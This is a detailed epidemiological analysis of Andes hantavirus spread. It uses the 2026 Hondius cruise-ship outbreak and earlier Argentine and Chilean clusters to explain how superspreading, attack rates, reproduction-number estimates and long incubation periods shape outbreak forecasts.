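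Three people caused 21 of the 33 infections that followed the first, an average of seven each, according to the Belfer Center commentary. The other 31 patients caused 12, or about 0.4 each. An investigator who saw only those 31 would have thought the virus could barely spread.

The investigators found no significant mutation that explained the three superspreaders. They did find high levels of virus in the patients' blood and signs of liver injury, and the three had met many people while ill. This favours unusual patients over an unusual strain as the explanation, at least for Epuyén. It also means that sequencing the virus could not have identified the superspreaders in advance.

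Health authorities traced contacts, quarantined exposed people and temporarily closed a health facility. Staff used protective equipment more. In January 2019 a judge ordered 85 residents to stay at home for at least 30 days.

These measures very probably helped bring R below 1, but it is hard to say how much. Three people caused almost two-thirds of the spread, so the outbreak would also have slowed if, by chance, no fourth superspreader had appeared. It seems clear that the largest events happened when people with early symptoms mixed with others without knowing what they had. The same was true on the *Hondius* in April, but by the time the passengers flew home in May, they and the authorities knew about the virus.

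### How risky each kind of contact is

Parties and wakes are a poor guide to the risk per contact, because investigators focus on the events where people caught the virus. A better method is to list everyone around each patient and measure the share who fall ill, called the *attack rate*.

In a study published in 2007, Ferrés, Vial and colleagues followed 476 people in Chile who lived with 76 patients. Sixteen of the 476 (3.4%) developed the disease. The rate was 17.6% among the patients' sexual partners and 1.2% among everyone else in the household.

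The percentages imply that roughly 62 of the contacts were partners and that about 11 of them fell ill, out of 16 cases in all. With numbers that small, the true attack rate for partners could be between about 10% and 29%. Even 10% is far above the 1.2%, or about one in 80, for other people who shared a home with a patient, ate there and used the same bathroom.

The study doesn't show that the virus spreads through sex. Partners also kiss, breathe the same air all night in a shared bed, and often nurse each other. Some couples may instead have both caught the virus from rodents, for example while cleaning out the same infested shed.

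The main difficulty in studying whether hantaviruses spread between people is ruling out shared exposure to rodents. A 2022 review by Toledo and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't firmly support such spread for any hantavirus, largely because so few studies could exclude a common source. Pennisi and colleagues reached a more confident conclusion in 2026, with 11 more studies and better genetic evidence. Still, of the 20 studies they found that pointed to spread between people, only five documented it without an obvious rodent exposure. Eleven described suspected or probable spread, and in the other four, both spread between people and infection from rodents remained possible.

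The time between cases helps show whether one patient infected another or both caught the virus from a common source. An early investigation reported a gap of three days between two linked patients, much shorter than the usual three weeks, and Pennisi and colleagues reasonably treat that as a sign of a common source. Genomes also help, because viruses from different places differ more than viruses from one chain of transmission.

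Pennisi and colleagues could extract an attack rate from only three of the 33 studies in the review. One covered the Chilean households. The other two covered a group of 20 contacts and the 53 contacts of the traveller who brought the virus to the United States in 2018, and nobody in either group was infected.

The absence of infections among the 53 American contacts may simply reflect how few contacts there were. If each had a 1.2% risk, the Chilean figure for ordinary household contacts, the chance that all of them would escape infection is 0.988⁵³, or about 53%, so the result is consistent with that figure. Pennisi and colleagues regard the result as what one would expect when the first patient caught the virus from a rodent, but every chain of transmission starts with such a patient.

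### Spread before people are plainly ill

If people pass on the virus only once they have an obvious fever, health workers have a good chance of isolating them in time, but isolation comes too late for some of their contacts if they pass it on while they feel well.

Some of the disagreement about whether Andes virus spreads before illness comes from different meanings of "before". A *presymptomatic* person is infected but has no symptoms yet. Someone in the *prodrome* has early, vague symptoms, such as tiredness or a slight fever, and may still go to a party. *The Changing Landscape of Hantavirus Infections* (De Maria, Branda and colleagues, 2026) treats spread during the prodrome as established, and the Epuyén outbreak supports this. Presymptomatic spread is much less certain.

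Jason Andrews of Stanford University and Isaac Bogoch of the University of Toronto re-examined the contact records from El Bolsón and Epuyén in a *Lancet Microbe* comment, which Wu (2026) summarises. They found that a quarter of transmission happened before the start of severe illness with fever, headache and muscle pain. The most contagious 20% of cases caused 81% of infections. In their simulations, seven out of ten cases infected nobody.

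The estimate of superspreading looks solid, because Guo and colleagues got nearly the same result from a wider set of Argentine clusters, where 23.4% of cases caused 80% of transmission. The estimate of a quarter is less certain, because the two outbreaks had only 52 cases in total. A quarter is therefore roughly a dozen infections, and their dates depend on what patients remembered. The estimate also counts everyone infected before the source patient became severely ill, so all of the dozen could have caught the virus from people who already felt slightly unwell.

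The *Hondius* provided more direct evidence about people without symptoms. Laboratories tested the quarantined contacts every week. Van den Berg and colleagues report that one of them, a traveller from the ship, had infectious virus in a blood sample taken five days before symptoms began. The sample contained a lot of viral RNA but no antibodies yet.

The Chilean household study had already found viral RNA in the blood of contacts 5 to 15 days before they fell ill. *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections* cautions that RNA found this early may not come from infectious virus, but the virus in the *Hondius* traveller was infectious.

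In October 2026, however, Guo and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of transmission from people without symptoms. This is consistent with the laboratory result, because growing virus from blood shows that the virus is intact and can infect cells in a dish. To infect another person, enough virus must also get into saliva or some other fluid, and then into that person. A presymptomatic person may have a lot of virus in the blood but very little in the mouth. The traveller from the *Hondius* was in quarantine, so there was little opportunity to learn whether they could infect others.

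However, the lack of clear evidence for presymptomatic transmission offers limited reassurance, because such transmission is hard to prove. Investigators need someone who met the patient before the first symptoms and not afterwards. Couples rarely separate when one of them gets a fever, so if a woman infects her husband the day before she feels ill, investigators will probably attribute the infection to the days that followed. At Epuyén, they could link 17 of the 33 infections to the first day of the source's fever, so small errors in the dates could hide transmission that happened before symptoms began.

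There is another way to approach the question, which doesn't depend on catching anyone in the act. The serial interval consists of the delay between the source's first symptoms and the transmission, plus the incubation period of the person infected. So on average

$$\text{delay} = \text{serial interval} - \text{incubation period}$$

Using the medians from Pennisi and colleagues, the delay between first symptoms and transmission is one day (21.8 − 20.8). Using the mean serial interval from Guo and colleagues (21.9 days) and WHO's mean incubation period (22 days), it is about zero. If transmission happens around the day of the first symptoms on average, and the timing varies, some transmission probably happens before symptoms begin.

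This is suggestive, but the margin of error is several days. The 95% interval for the mean serial interval runs from 19.0 to 25.8 days, so transmission could occur, on average, anywhere from three days before the source's symptoms begin to almost four days after. The reasoning is also partly circular, because researchers often calculate an incubation period by assuming that infection happened at a particular party or visit, and they choose one when the source was already ill.

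The cases ashore provide little evidence about how easily the virus spreads between people. The two men who fell ill in Switzerland and on Tristan da Cunha had spent about one and two weeks ashore before their symptoms started, and neither infected anyone. If seven out of ten cases infect nobody, the chance that two cases would infect nobody is about half.

Overall, the evidence fits best with some transmission in the last day or so before symptoms and much more once they start. The timing matters for forecasting because it affects how much isolation can reduce spread. Suppose R is 2.1, as it was early in the Epuyén outbreak, and authorities isolate every patient at the start of severe illness. If a quarter of transmission happens before then, R falls to about 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. With the same timing, R would have to start above 4 for the outbreak to continue.

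That calculation assumes that somebody recognises the illness at once, but on the *Hondius* nobody did for 29 days. It also assumes isolation at the first severe symptoms, which temperature checks at an airport can't guarantee. The 42-day quarantine was safer because it applied to high-risk contacts whether or not they felt ill. It also made the question of presymptomatic spread much less important for forecasting the outbreak after mid-May.

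### What was different on the ship

Patients in the Chilean households exposed about six people each on average, while the first patient on the *Hondius* exposed everyone on board. WHO listed close quarters, shared indoor spaces and frequent contact among the conditions that had probably helped the virus spread. Passengers ate and went on excursions together, and many shared cabins.

Contact tracers normally separate high-risk contacts from the rest. In this outbreak, high-risk contacts included anyone who had spent more than 15 minutes in total unprotected within two metres of a patient, shared meals with a patient or handled a patient's bedding. Over several weeks on a small ship, almost anyone could have met that definition. Authorities therefore treated everyone aboard as high-risk unless they had consistently worn protective equipment.

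Apart from the first man, 12 of the 181 people on the voyage caught the virus, an attack rate of 6.6%. That is more than five times the rate for ordinary household contacts in Chile, but well below the rate for partners. The comparison may slightly overstate how easily the virus spread on the ship, because several infectious people could have exposed the same passenger. More than nine out of ten people aboard avoided infection despite sharing meals and corridors for weeks, with no special precautions for most of that time.

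The length of the voyage mattered because the virus is slow to cause illness. Passengers on a weekend cruise would have gone home long before the second patient fell ill, and the infections would have come to light in different countries. The *Hondius* kept most of its passengers together for almost six weeks, which gave the virus time for a second round of infections aboard but also kept most of the people at risk in one place, where authorities could find them.

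Caring for the sick also exposed people to the virus. The ship's doctor was among the cases, which fits the earlier pattern of health workers catching the virus before anyone has diagnosed it.

Age probably affected deaths more than infections. WHO warned that hantaviruses kill a larger share of older patients. Passengers were somewhat more likely to catch the virus than the crew, who were generally younger, but with only 13 cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

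### The genomes and the fear of a mutated virus

A cluster this large on a ship made some people worry that the virus had changed. If it had become more contagious, earlier outbreaks would have been a poor guide to this one. Sequencing the virus's genome was the best way to check, and the first genome became available early.

On 8 May, Swiss scientists published the genome of the virus from the patient in Switzerland. The virologist Damien Tully told the Science Media Centre that he saw no sign of a fundamentally new strain, and that the virus was closely related to known viruses from people and rodents. But a single genome could not show whether the patient had caught the virus from a rodent or from another passenger.

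Additional genomes provided better evidence on that question. By mid-May, near-identical genomes were known from five patients, differing by no more than one letter each out of about 12,000. If the patients had caught the virus from rodents in several places, their genomes would have varied more. A single contaminated place could still have infected several people with near-identical viruses, but the timing makes this less likely, because the first man fell ill more than two weeks before anyone else and the later cases continued until the end of May.

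In November 2026, Oude Munnink and colleagues published the fullest analysis in *Science*, combining genomes from 10 of the 13 patients with their symptom dates and contacts aboard. Gavi's *Death on the high seas* reports their conclusion that one or a few people caught the virus from rodents before boarding and that it then spread between people on the ship. It was an existing Andes virus that could already spread between people. The scientists wrote that the result "counters public speculation about a 'mutated' or engineered virus". Agencia SINC's *Dos estudios rastrean hasta la Patagonia el brote de hantavirus* also reports that no mutation had made it more contagious.

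This is good evidence, though a genome can't directly show how contagious a virus is. Bal and colleagues warn that no single known mutation in Andes virus reliably signals greater spread, so the conclusion depends on the virus's resemblance to older ones whose behaviour scientists have already observed. It also fits the outcome, since a much more contagious virus would probably have infected somebody ashore. The earlier Argentine and Chilean outbreaks therefore remained a fair guide for forecasters, as the first genomes had already suggested in May.

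A second study in *Science* looked for the origin of the infection. The closest relatives of the virus came from a 2018 outbreak at Villa Meliquina, in the Argentine province of Neuquén. The Dutch couple had been in Neuquén about 62 days before the man's first symptoms, according to News.at's *Hantavirus auf Kreuzfahrtschiff* (2026), but the study gives a maximum incubation period of 40 days. The researchers suggest that an unidentified person may have infected the couple later, that infected rodents may have travelled in their motorhome, or that something else may have contaminated the vehicle.

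Investigators found no rodents on the ship, but Consuelo Giménez, a parasitologist at the University of Alcalá, said it was still possible that there had been some, according to La Voz de Asturias' *La ciencia reconstruye el brote de hantavirus del crucero Hondius* (2026). Rodents aboard would have made the virus look more contagious between people than it was, so a forecast that ignored them would have overestimated its spread.

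### What to look up first for a rare pathogen

Someone forecasting an unfamiliar outbreak may have only a few hours to read about the pathogen. These facts are the most useful ones to find first:

- When people become infectious, compared with when they feel ill enough to stay at home or see a doctor.
- What share of contacts fall ill, separately for partners, other household members, health workers and casual contacts, and how many people the studies followed.
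- What share of cases infect nobody, and how many people the most contagious patients infected.
- Where the largest clusters happened, and what changed shortly before they ended.
- Whether investigators could rule out a shared animal source when they attributed infections to spread between people.
- Whether the first genomes resemble those of earlier outbreaks.

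## Estimating how many people each case infects

Two published estimates of R, the average number of people each case infects, differ ninefold for Andes virus: 0.24 and 2.17. If R is 0.24, one infected person starts a chain of 1.3 cases on average, including the first, whereas at 2.17 the chain can keep growing until people change how they mix. The same two researchers at Kyoto University published both estimates, a month apart, using data from nearly the same patients.

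The estimates differ because they average over different patients. The 0.24 covers every recorded patient, most of whom infected nobody. The 2.17 covers only patients who exposed others in places such as parties, buses and a cruise ship. R depends on the group of people and the setting, so a forecaster has to choose the estimate whose setting matches the one being forecast.

### The model behind the estimates

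Most of the estimates use the negative binomial model, which combines differences between patients with chance. Each patient has their own expected number of infections, which depends on factors such as how much virus they shed and how many people they meet. These expected numbers vary around R, and k describes how widely. The actual number also depends on chance, so a patient expected to infect two people may infect none, or five. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* describes the expected numbers with a gamma distribution and the chance variation around them with a Poisson distribution.

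Nishiura and Amemiya estimated R at 0.24 and k at 0.14. The share of cases that infect nobody is then

$$p_0 = \left(1 + \frac{R}{k}\right)^{-k} = \left(1 + \frac{0.24}{0.14}\right)^{-0.14} \approx 0.87$$

In one table, 295 of 339 first patients (87%) infected nobody. Guo and colleagues estimated R at 0.74 and k at 0.64, which implies a 61% chance that a case infects nobody. In their data, 57% of clusters had no onward spread. This close agreement is weaker evidence for the estimates than it appears, because the researchers chose R and k to fit the same data.

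The model also gives the average size of a cluster. The first patient infects R people on average, they infect R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the sum is finite:

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

For R = 0.24, the formula gives an average of 1.32 cases per introduction. Dividing the 448 cases in the table by the 339 introductions also gives 1.32. The average rises to 3.8 for R = 0.74 and 25 for R = 0.96, so a small error in R changes the average a lot when R is close to 1. The dispersion parameter k isn't in the formula because it affects how cases are divided among clusters but not the average.

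### Fitting the sizes of past clusters

Cluster sizes are much easier to collect than records of who infected whom, and they are enough to estimate both R and k. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) describes the method. A computer tries many pairs of values for R and k and keeps the pair that makes the recorded sizes most probable. Nishiura and Amemiya did this for the 339 introductions and got 95% confidence intervals of 0.18 to 0.34 for R and 0.08 to 0.25 for k.

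As a check, they pointed out that if R is below 1, it should equal the share of cases that did not come from rodents. Of the 448 patients, 339 were the first in their cluster and were counted as rodent infections, which leaves 109, or 24%. This has to match the first estimate, because Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith proved that the best-fitting R is always the number of secondary cases divided by all cases. The check repeats that division, so neither it nor the match between the two values of 1.32 above is independent evidence.

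The check gives a narrower interval, 0.20 to 0.28, but this is misleading because it treats the 448 patients as independent, although 50 of them belong to two clusters. Those clusters contain 48 of the 109 secondary cases. Without the two clusters, R would be 0.15.

A more demanding test compares the observed number of clusters of each size with the number the fitted model predicts. The expected numbers below follow from R = 0.24 and k = 0.14.

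| Final cluster size | Expected among 339 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 295 | 295 |
| 2 | 23 | 29 |
| 3 to 5 | 16 | 13 |
| 6 to 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 or more | 0.3 | 2 |

The model fits clusters of up to five cases well but larger ones badly. It predicts about five medium-sized clusters, and there were none. Under the model, the chance that any of the 339 clusters would reach 34 cases, as the Epuyén outbreak did, is only about one in 200. A higher R with a lower k would make large clusters more likely, but two clusters are too few to show whether those values are right. The most likely explanation for the poor fit is that a single R and k cannot describe transmission both in a farmhouse and at a crowded wake. Using 0.24 for the *Hondius* would have meant relying on the model where it fits worst.

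**Missed single cases** push this estimate of R up. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues, 2013) gives a hypothetical example in which the true R is 0.7, doctors notice 1% of cases, and investigators then find everyone else in the cluster. Larger clusters are more likely to be noticed, so the average detected cluster has 18.3 cases, compared with 3.3 for all clusters. Putting 18.3 into the formula for cluster size gives an R of about 0.95.

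Andes virus usually makes people too ill for cases to be missed that often, so the error should be much smaller. Kim and Donnelly's central estimate for Argentina is 3.2 real cases for every recorded one. If that ratio applies to single cases, the estimate of R falls from 0.24 to about 0.10.

Missed cases can also bias R downwards, for example when untested mild infections make one cluster look like several single cases. For Andes virus the upward bias is probably larger, because a doctor who has just diagnosed one hantavirus patient will check the patient's family carefully for infection.

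Counting people who caught the virus from rodents as if other people had infected them also raises the estimate of R. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith measured this effect using data on monkeypox (now called mpox) in Zaire in the 1980s, where field teams had identified 22 extra patients within larger clusters who had caught the virus from animals. Treating each cluster as a single chain of human transmission, instead of counting those patients as infected by animals, raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.40.

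The same mistake is easy to make with a couple who cleaned out a shed together. If each of the 29 pairs in the Andes table were two people infected by the same rodents, R would be 0.18. The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone in rural Patagonia who catches the virus from a neighbour has probably been near rodents too.

### Working out who infected whom

An investigator who has the whole transmission tree can count the infections each patient caused and take the average. Martinez, Di Paola and colleagues (2020), in *"Super-Spreaders" and Person-to-Person Transmission of Andes Virus in Argentina*, did this for the Epuyén outbreak using interviews, contact tracing and 27 viral genomes. They estimated a median R of 2.12 before control measures, which began after 18 confirmed cases, and 0.96 afterwards.

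Averaging over the whole tree would have been useless. The 34 patients caused 33 infections, or 0.97 each. Any chain that starts with one person and ends must give an average below 1, because the first patient counts as a case but nobody in the chain infected them. The *Hondius* gives 12/13, or 0.92, for the same reason. (The Belfer Center commentary quotes 1.19 for the whole of the Epuyén outbreak, probably because that estimate averages over time rather than over patients.)

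Splitting the outbreak by date solves that problem but can inflate the estimate of R for the early period. Authorities step in after an outbreak has grown, so the period before they act nearly always includes unusually heavy spread by chance. In Epuyén, the first patient infected five people, the second infected six, and a third infected ten at the second patient's wake, according to deplatformdisease in *People are panicking over how hantavirus spreads*. Had the third patient stayed at home, the outbreak might not have grown large enough to be studied. Estimates of R therefore leave out villages where a sick person went to a gathering and infected no one.

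For these reasons, 2.12 is probably too high even for a Patagonian village with no control measures. It is also imprecise, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 1.24 to 3.35. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* fitted k to the early part of the same tree and got 0.316. With R at 2.12 and k at 0.316, 52% of cases infect nobody, and the others infect four or five people each on average.

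The estimate could also be too high if some people caught the virus from rodents but were counted as infected by another person. A systematic review that deplatformdisease quotes found no sign that the Epuyén investigators had looked for shared exposure to rodents. Genomes are less useful for telling the two routes apart here than they were on the *Hondius*, because people who stay in one area can catch almost identical viruses from local animals. Still, rodents are a poor explanation for ten guests at one wake falling ill.

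Other gaps in the transmission tree matter less. Four patients had more than one possible source of infection. Assigning them to a different source changes who counts as a superspreader, and therefore k, but not the total number of infections.

The estimate of 0.96 after the measures is also hard to interpret. At that value, each remaining patient would start a further chain of 25 cases on average. But there were only 16 more confirmed cases in total, and some of those people had probably caught the virus before the measures began. So either isolation worked better than the estimate implies, or chance kept the outbreak small.

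### Pooling the best-documented clusters

Guo and colleagues took their 88 clusters from five Argentine studies. They estimated R at 0.74, with a credible interval of 0.28 to 1.29, so R could have been above or below 1. The interval for k was 0.36 to 1.16.

Part of the gap between the R estimates of 0.74 and 0.24 arises because thoroughly investigated clusters include few ordinary single cases, which raises the estimate of R. The shortage of single cases also raises the estimate of k, as Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found in simulations, because single cases are the main sign that transmission is uneven. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues' k is more than four times Nishiura and Amemiya's.

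The averaging method probably matters too. The 88 clusters supplied 76 dated transmissions. If those were all the transmissions, dividing them by the 164 patients (88 first patients and 76 later ones) would give an R of 0.46. R would be somewhat higher if there were other transmissions without dates. Guo and colleagues instead used a model that lets R differ between viral lineages and estimates a typical value across them. In such a model, a lineage known mainly from one explosive outbreak can count for almost as much as one with dozens of isolated patients.

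This makes 0.74 a reasonable estimate of how well a strain spreads once people have started investigating it, but a poor guide to how many people the next farmer with a fever will infect. Guo and colleagues report similar results after leaving out the sporadic cases, which fits this reading, since those cases evidently had little effect on their estimate.

### Homes, hospitals and everywhere else

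Amemiya and Nishiura tried to separate transmission by setting. They took 445 patients from eight published studies and a WHO report on the *Hondius*, and grouped those who had infected someone by where the infection happened.

| Setting | Patients who infected someone there | R | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 41 | 0.13 | 0.09–0.35 |
| Hospital | 6 | 0.33 | 0.01–1.27 |
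| Other | 7 | 2.17 | 0.37–6.90 |

The patients add up to 54, although the letter gives a total of 55. The seven patients in the last row infected people on two car trips, on a bus, in a workplace, at a party, at a wake and on the *Hondius*.

Patients who infected nobody can't be sorted directly by setting, because the setting is where a patient infected others. Amemiya and Nishiura assumed that k is the same in every setting (they estimated 0.29) and used the negative binomial formula to calculate how many of these patients belong to each. The calculated total had to come close to the observed number.

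For the "other" settings the formula gives

$$p_0 = \left(1 + \frac{2.17}{0.29}\right)^{-0.29} \approx 0.54$$

If 54% infect nobody, the seven patients who infected someone are the other 46%, so about eight infected nobody. The estimate of 2.17 therefore describes about 15 people who caused some 33 infections. It implies that only 15 of 445 patients exposed anyone in a vehicle, a workplace or a gathering. That is hard to believe, because patients often spent the first days of their illness thinking they had flu. If 100 of them exposed someone in these settings, the same 33 infections would give an R of 0.33.

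This estimate is biased upward, possibly by a very large amount, because nobody has a reason to record a bus trip unless a passenger later falls ill. The household estimate is less biased, because almost every patient lives with someone and doctors routinely ask about the family.

The same arithmetic reconciles 0.13 and 2.17 with 0.24. The fitted model assigns about 400 patients to households, 30 to hospitals and 15 to everywhere else. Weighted by those numbers, the three values of R average about 0.21, because the crowded places have a high R but very few of the patients.

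### The estimate from the Hondius

WHO based its figure of 0.7 on the dates of the *Hondius* cases. The figure is an effective reproduction number, which describes spread at a particular time under the precautions then in force. WHO dated the estimate 22 May but gave no uncertainty interval.

A rough reconstruction gives the same number. Suppose the first man infected the seven people who fell ill between 21 April and 1 May, and those seven infected the last five. R was then 7 in the first generation, 5/7 (about 0.7) in the second, and 0 in the third. Actual transmission was probably less tidy. *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections* describes as many as three successive generations of spread. Still, the estimate depends greatly on when R is measured. It is also sensitive to a few cases, since two more or two fewer late cases would have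 moved the second-generation estimate to 1.0 or 0.4.

The estimate of 0.7 combines spread on the ship in early April with spread among passengers in quarantine. It is much too low for the ship and probably too high for quarantine. The late cases probably caught the virus aboard, before or around the time that everyone learned what it was. If several people were already infected when they boarded, the estimate is also too high because it counts some transmissions that never happened.

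Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Scenario Analysis of Andes Virus Outbreak aboard MV Hondius Cruise Ship*, tested whether the 13 cases could determine R. They simulated 100,000 outbreaks with different values of R and different numbers of people infected at boarding, and kept the 1% that came closest to the real weekly counts. When they allowed R to go up to 3, the R values in the simulations they kept clustered towards 3. When they raised the limit to 4, the values shifted towards 4. This suggests that the 13 cases could not determine R, because informative data would have favoured a value inside the range.

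Subedi and colleagues' high values don't contradict WHO's 0.7. They assumed that R stayed constant for the whole period, so the burst of cases in late April dominated the fit. The starting point was also uncertain. In the best-supported scenario, three people were already incubating the virus when they boarded, which would leave 10 infections to explain instead of 12. Subedi and colleagues therefore used R values from the Epuyén outbreak for their main scenarios, and warned that such values are specific to the settings they came from.

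A Glasgow preprint, *Rapid modelling of the 2026 Andes virus outbreak predicts limited transmissibility* (2026), instead estimated the probability of transmission per close contact, which should transfer better from one setting to another. R is roughly the number of close contacts multiplied by that probability, so when passengers leave a ship for a flat in Madrid, a forecaster can keep the probability and change the number of contacts. This works only if "close contact" means the same thing in both places.

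### Choosing a value for the question

By early May the *Hondius* raised several questions that needed different values of R. The last column gives the more likely direction of error.

| Question | Starting value of R | Cases infecting nobody | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new rodent infection in Patagonia spread? | 0.24 | 87% | Too high |
| How well does a strain spread once investigators suspect human transmission? | 0.74 | 61% | Too high |
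| How fast can the virus spread in a group that mixes closely and doesn't know about it? | 2.12 | 52% | Too high, with a wide interval |
| Will a passenger who has gone home infect the household? | 0.13 | 90% | Either direction |
| How many more people will each case from the ship infect after mid-May? | 0.7 | Not estimated | Too high |

Most of the errors make the estimates too high, because investigators tend to study outbreaks that spread and report patients who infect someone. This bias doesn't justify lowering every value or dismissing the danger. The third row best describes the ship in April, and even at its lower limit of 1.24, an unnoticed outbreak would tend to grow.

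The household value is an average over everyone who lived with a patient, but in the Chilean study of household contacts, sexual partners ran a much higher risk than other relatives. The forecast should therefore use a higher value for a passenger going home to a spouse than for one going home to a flatmate, and a lower value than either for a passenger already in quarantine.

### From a crowded room to the general population

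The virus could have an R of 2 at a party and still not spread through a city. The guests go home, and most of those infected spend the first days of their illness with a few relatives or alone in bed. The virus would keep spreading at the same rate only if they went to similar parties while infectious, and the people they infected there did the same.

Amemiya and Nishiura's estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose every patient infects 0.13 people at home, and a share *q* of patients also mix in a crowded place and infect another 2.17 each. Then

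$$R = 0.13 + 2.17q$$

R exceeds 1 only if *q*, the share of patients who mix in crowded places, is above 40%. Adding the hospital R of 0.33 for every patient lowers that threshold to 25%. In the fitted data, *q* was about 3%. The true share was surely higher, but then R in crowded places was lower by the same factor. If 100 of the 445 patients had mixed in such places, R there would be 0.33, and the total R would stay below 1 even if every future patient mixed in them.

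*Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic* (Fraser, 2007) offers a better measure for this question, the number of households that each infected household goes on to infect. A virus can infect every member of a family and still die out if each infected family infects fewer than one other family on average. The same reasoning applies to the *Hondius* if the whole ship counts as one large household. The risk to the rest of the world depended on how many other households the ship would infect, which turned out to be none. R among the passengers affected that number only through how many of them went home infected.

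This argument could fail in several ways. People infected in one crowd may belong to others, as happened with mpox in sexual networks and with MERS in Korean hospitals. Before they feel ill enough to stay at home, patients may be more infectious than anyone thinks, which would raise *q*. The virus may also spread in settings unlike those in the records. Most of the 445 patients came from thinly populated parts of Argentina and Chile, and a commuter in a large city spends far more time in packed trains and offices than a farmer in Chubut. A change in the virus could raise R everywhere, including in households, so a sudden rise in infections among ordinary household contacts would be an early warning.

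Uneven transmission does not by itself prevent a pandemic. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k for COVID at about 0.1, lower than the 0.14 for Andes virus. Roughly 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. Many introductions died out, but others grew into large outbreaks because R was between 2 and 3 in ordinary life.

COVID also shows that an estimated R below 1 can be misleading. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* compiled data on 9,591 patients whose contacts had been traced, and found that they infected an average of 0.88 people each. Two-thirds infected nobody. A virus that spread at that average rate would die out, yet the data came from the middle of a pandemic. Contact tracers miss infections, and the people they follow are often already isolating, so their data can underestimate how widely a virus spreads.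 The estimates for Andes virus also depend on investigators finding the people each patient infected.

The two viruses differ in where patients caught them. Cauchemez and colleagues point out that when R is above 1, cases caught from other people soon far outnumber those caught from animals. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, none of the detected human cases were traced to pigs. In Bangladesh, about half of 122 patients with Nipah virus had caught it from its animal source, which implies an R of 0.51, close to the 0.48 from contact tracing.

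For Andes virus, about three-quarters of the patients in Nishiura and Amemiya's table counted as rodent infections. Some of those labels are surely wrong, because nearly everyone in the affected countryside has been near rodents. Even if half of the 295 single patients had caught the virus from another patient in the records, R would be only about 0.57.

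## Reading case counts during a long incubation period

By 20 April, one passenger on the *Hondius* had fallen ill, and he had died nine days earlier. Seven other people probably already had the virus, but the first of them did not develop symptoms until the next day. A forecaster could have inferred almost nothing about how many people were infected from the count of one case, even though it was correct.

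The count of eight cases on 8 May mostly reflected infections from about three weeks earlier, because symptoms of Andes virus take about three weeks to appear. A forecaster has to estimate how many infections have not yet caused symptoms, and wait a long time before treating a lack of new cases as good news.

### How long symptoms take to appear

In late May, WHO estimated a mean incubation period of 22 days from the earlier Argentine outbreaks and the ship's 13 cases. Pennisi and colleagues found a median of 20.8 days in past studies, with a range of 11 to 40 days. The two figures agree better than they seem to, because a few very long incubation periods raise the mean above the median.

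Other summaries differ a little more. The UK Health Security Agency's *Incubation and infectious period, asymptomatic or presymptomatic transmission and transmission route* (2026) found five independent reports on spread between people, with mean incubation periods from 21.6 to 27.5 days. CDC's *Interim Guidance for Public Health Assessment and Management of People* gives a median of 18 days.

Pennisi and colleagues found a median serial interval of 21.8 days. The means in the UKHSA summary range from 19.6 to 25.7 days.

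All of these figures are based on a few patients' memories of when they met an infected person and when they first felt unwell. UKHSA found that studies of the same patients sometimes gave different results. The differences matter little for a forecast made in early May, because under every estimate most of the recent infections would still be undetected.

Forecasters could have known this before the late-May figures were available. On 11 May, WHO's Olivier Le Polain put the average incubation period at about three weeks and the maximum at around 42 days, according to Daily Sabah's *Hantavirus most infectious as soon as symptoms begin, WHO says*.

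### How many cases were still to come on 8 May

To estimate the hidden infections, we need the whole spread of incubation periods as well as the average. A gamma distribution is a common choice for waiting times, because it can't go below zero and has a long tail of late cases. With a mean of 22 days and a standard deviation of 10, its density is

$$f(t) \propto t^{3.84}\,e^{-t/4.55}$$

where *t* is the number of days since infection. WHO didn't publish a standard deviation, but it did estimate that 96% of infected people would have symptoms by day 42 and 91% by day 35. The gamma distribution gives 95.9% and 89.5%, which is close enough. Its median is 20.5 days, near the 20.8 in the review.

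| Days since infection | Share with symptoms |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 8.5% |
| 14 | 22% |
| 21 | 52% |
| 28 | 76% |
| 35 | 89.5% |
| 42 | 95.9% |

Someone infected on 28 April had an 8.5% chance of having symptoms by 8 May, ten days later. Scaling the incubation curve down to CDC's median of 18 days raises that chance to about 13%. Using instead the smaller standard deviation of 7.4 days that UKHSA reports for adults in one study lowers it from 8.5% to about 2.5%.

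Suppose five people caught the virus on 28 April, each with a 91.5% chance of having no symptoms by 8 May. The chance that none of the five had symptoms by then is 0.915⁵, or 64%. For ten people it is 41%. The lack of a second wave on 8 May was therefore only weak evidence against there being ten hidden infections on the ship.

The known patients are a better guide. If the first man infected the other seven, he probably did so while he was ill, between 3 and 11 April. The middle of that period was 31 days before 8 May, long enough for 83% of infections to cause symptoms. Seven cases then imply about 8.4 infections, so one or two more people he had infected had yet to fall ill.

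The second round is harder to estimate. Five of the seven had been ill on the ship since 21 April: the first man's wife, the British and German passengers, the doctor and the guide. How many people they infected depends on R, and a forecaster could have tried several values:

| Assumed R | Infected by the five patients | Still to come, both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (all recorded introductions) | 1.2 | 3 |
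| 0.96 (Epuyén, after control measures) | 4.8 | 6 |
| 2.12 (Epuyén, before control measures) | 10.6 | 11 |

The last column adds the one or two late cases from the first round and excludes the 8.5% of second-round infections that would already show. It assumes quarantine stops a third round.

Five more people fell ill, on 8, 11, 14, 27 and 31 May. That total is close to the one in the middle row, but partly by luck. A forecaster could easily have defended an R nearer to 2.12, because nobody on the ship knew about the virus until 2 May. Transmission is also so uneven that, even if R was exactly 0.96, the number infected by five patients would typically differ from 4.8 by about four (using the k of 0.316 fitted to the early Epuyén outbreak).

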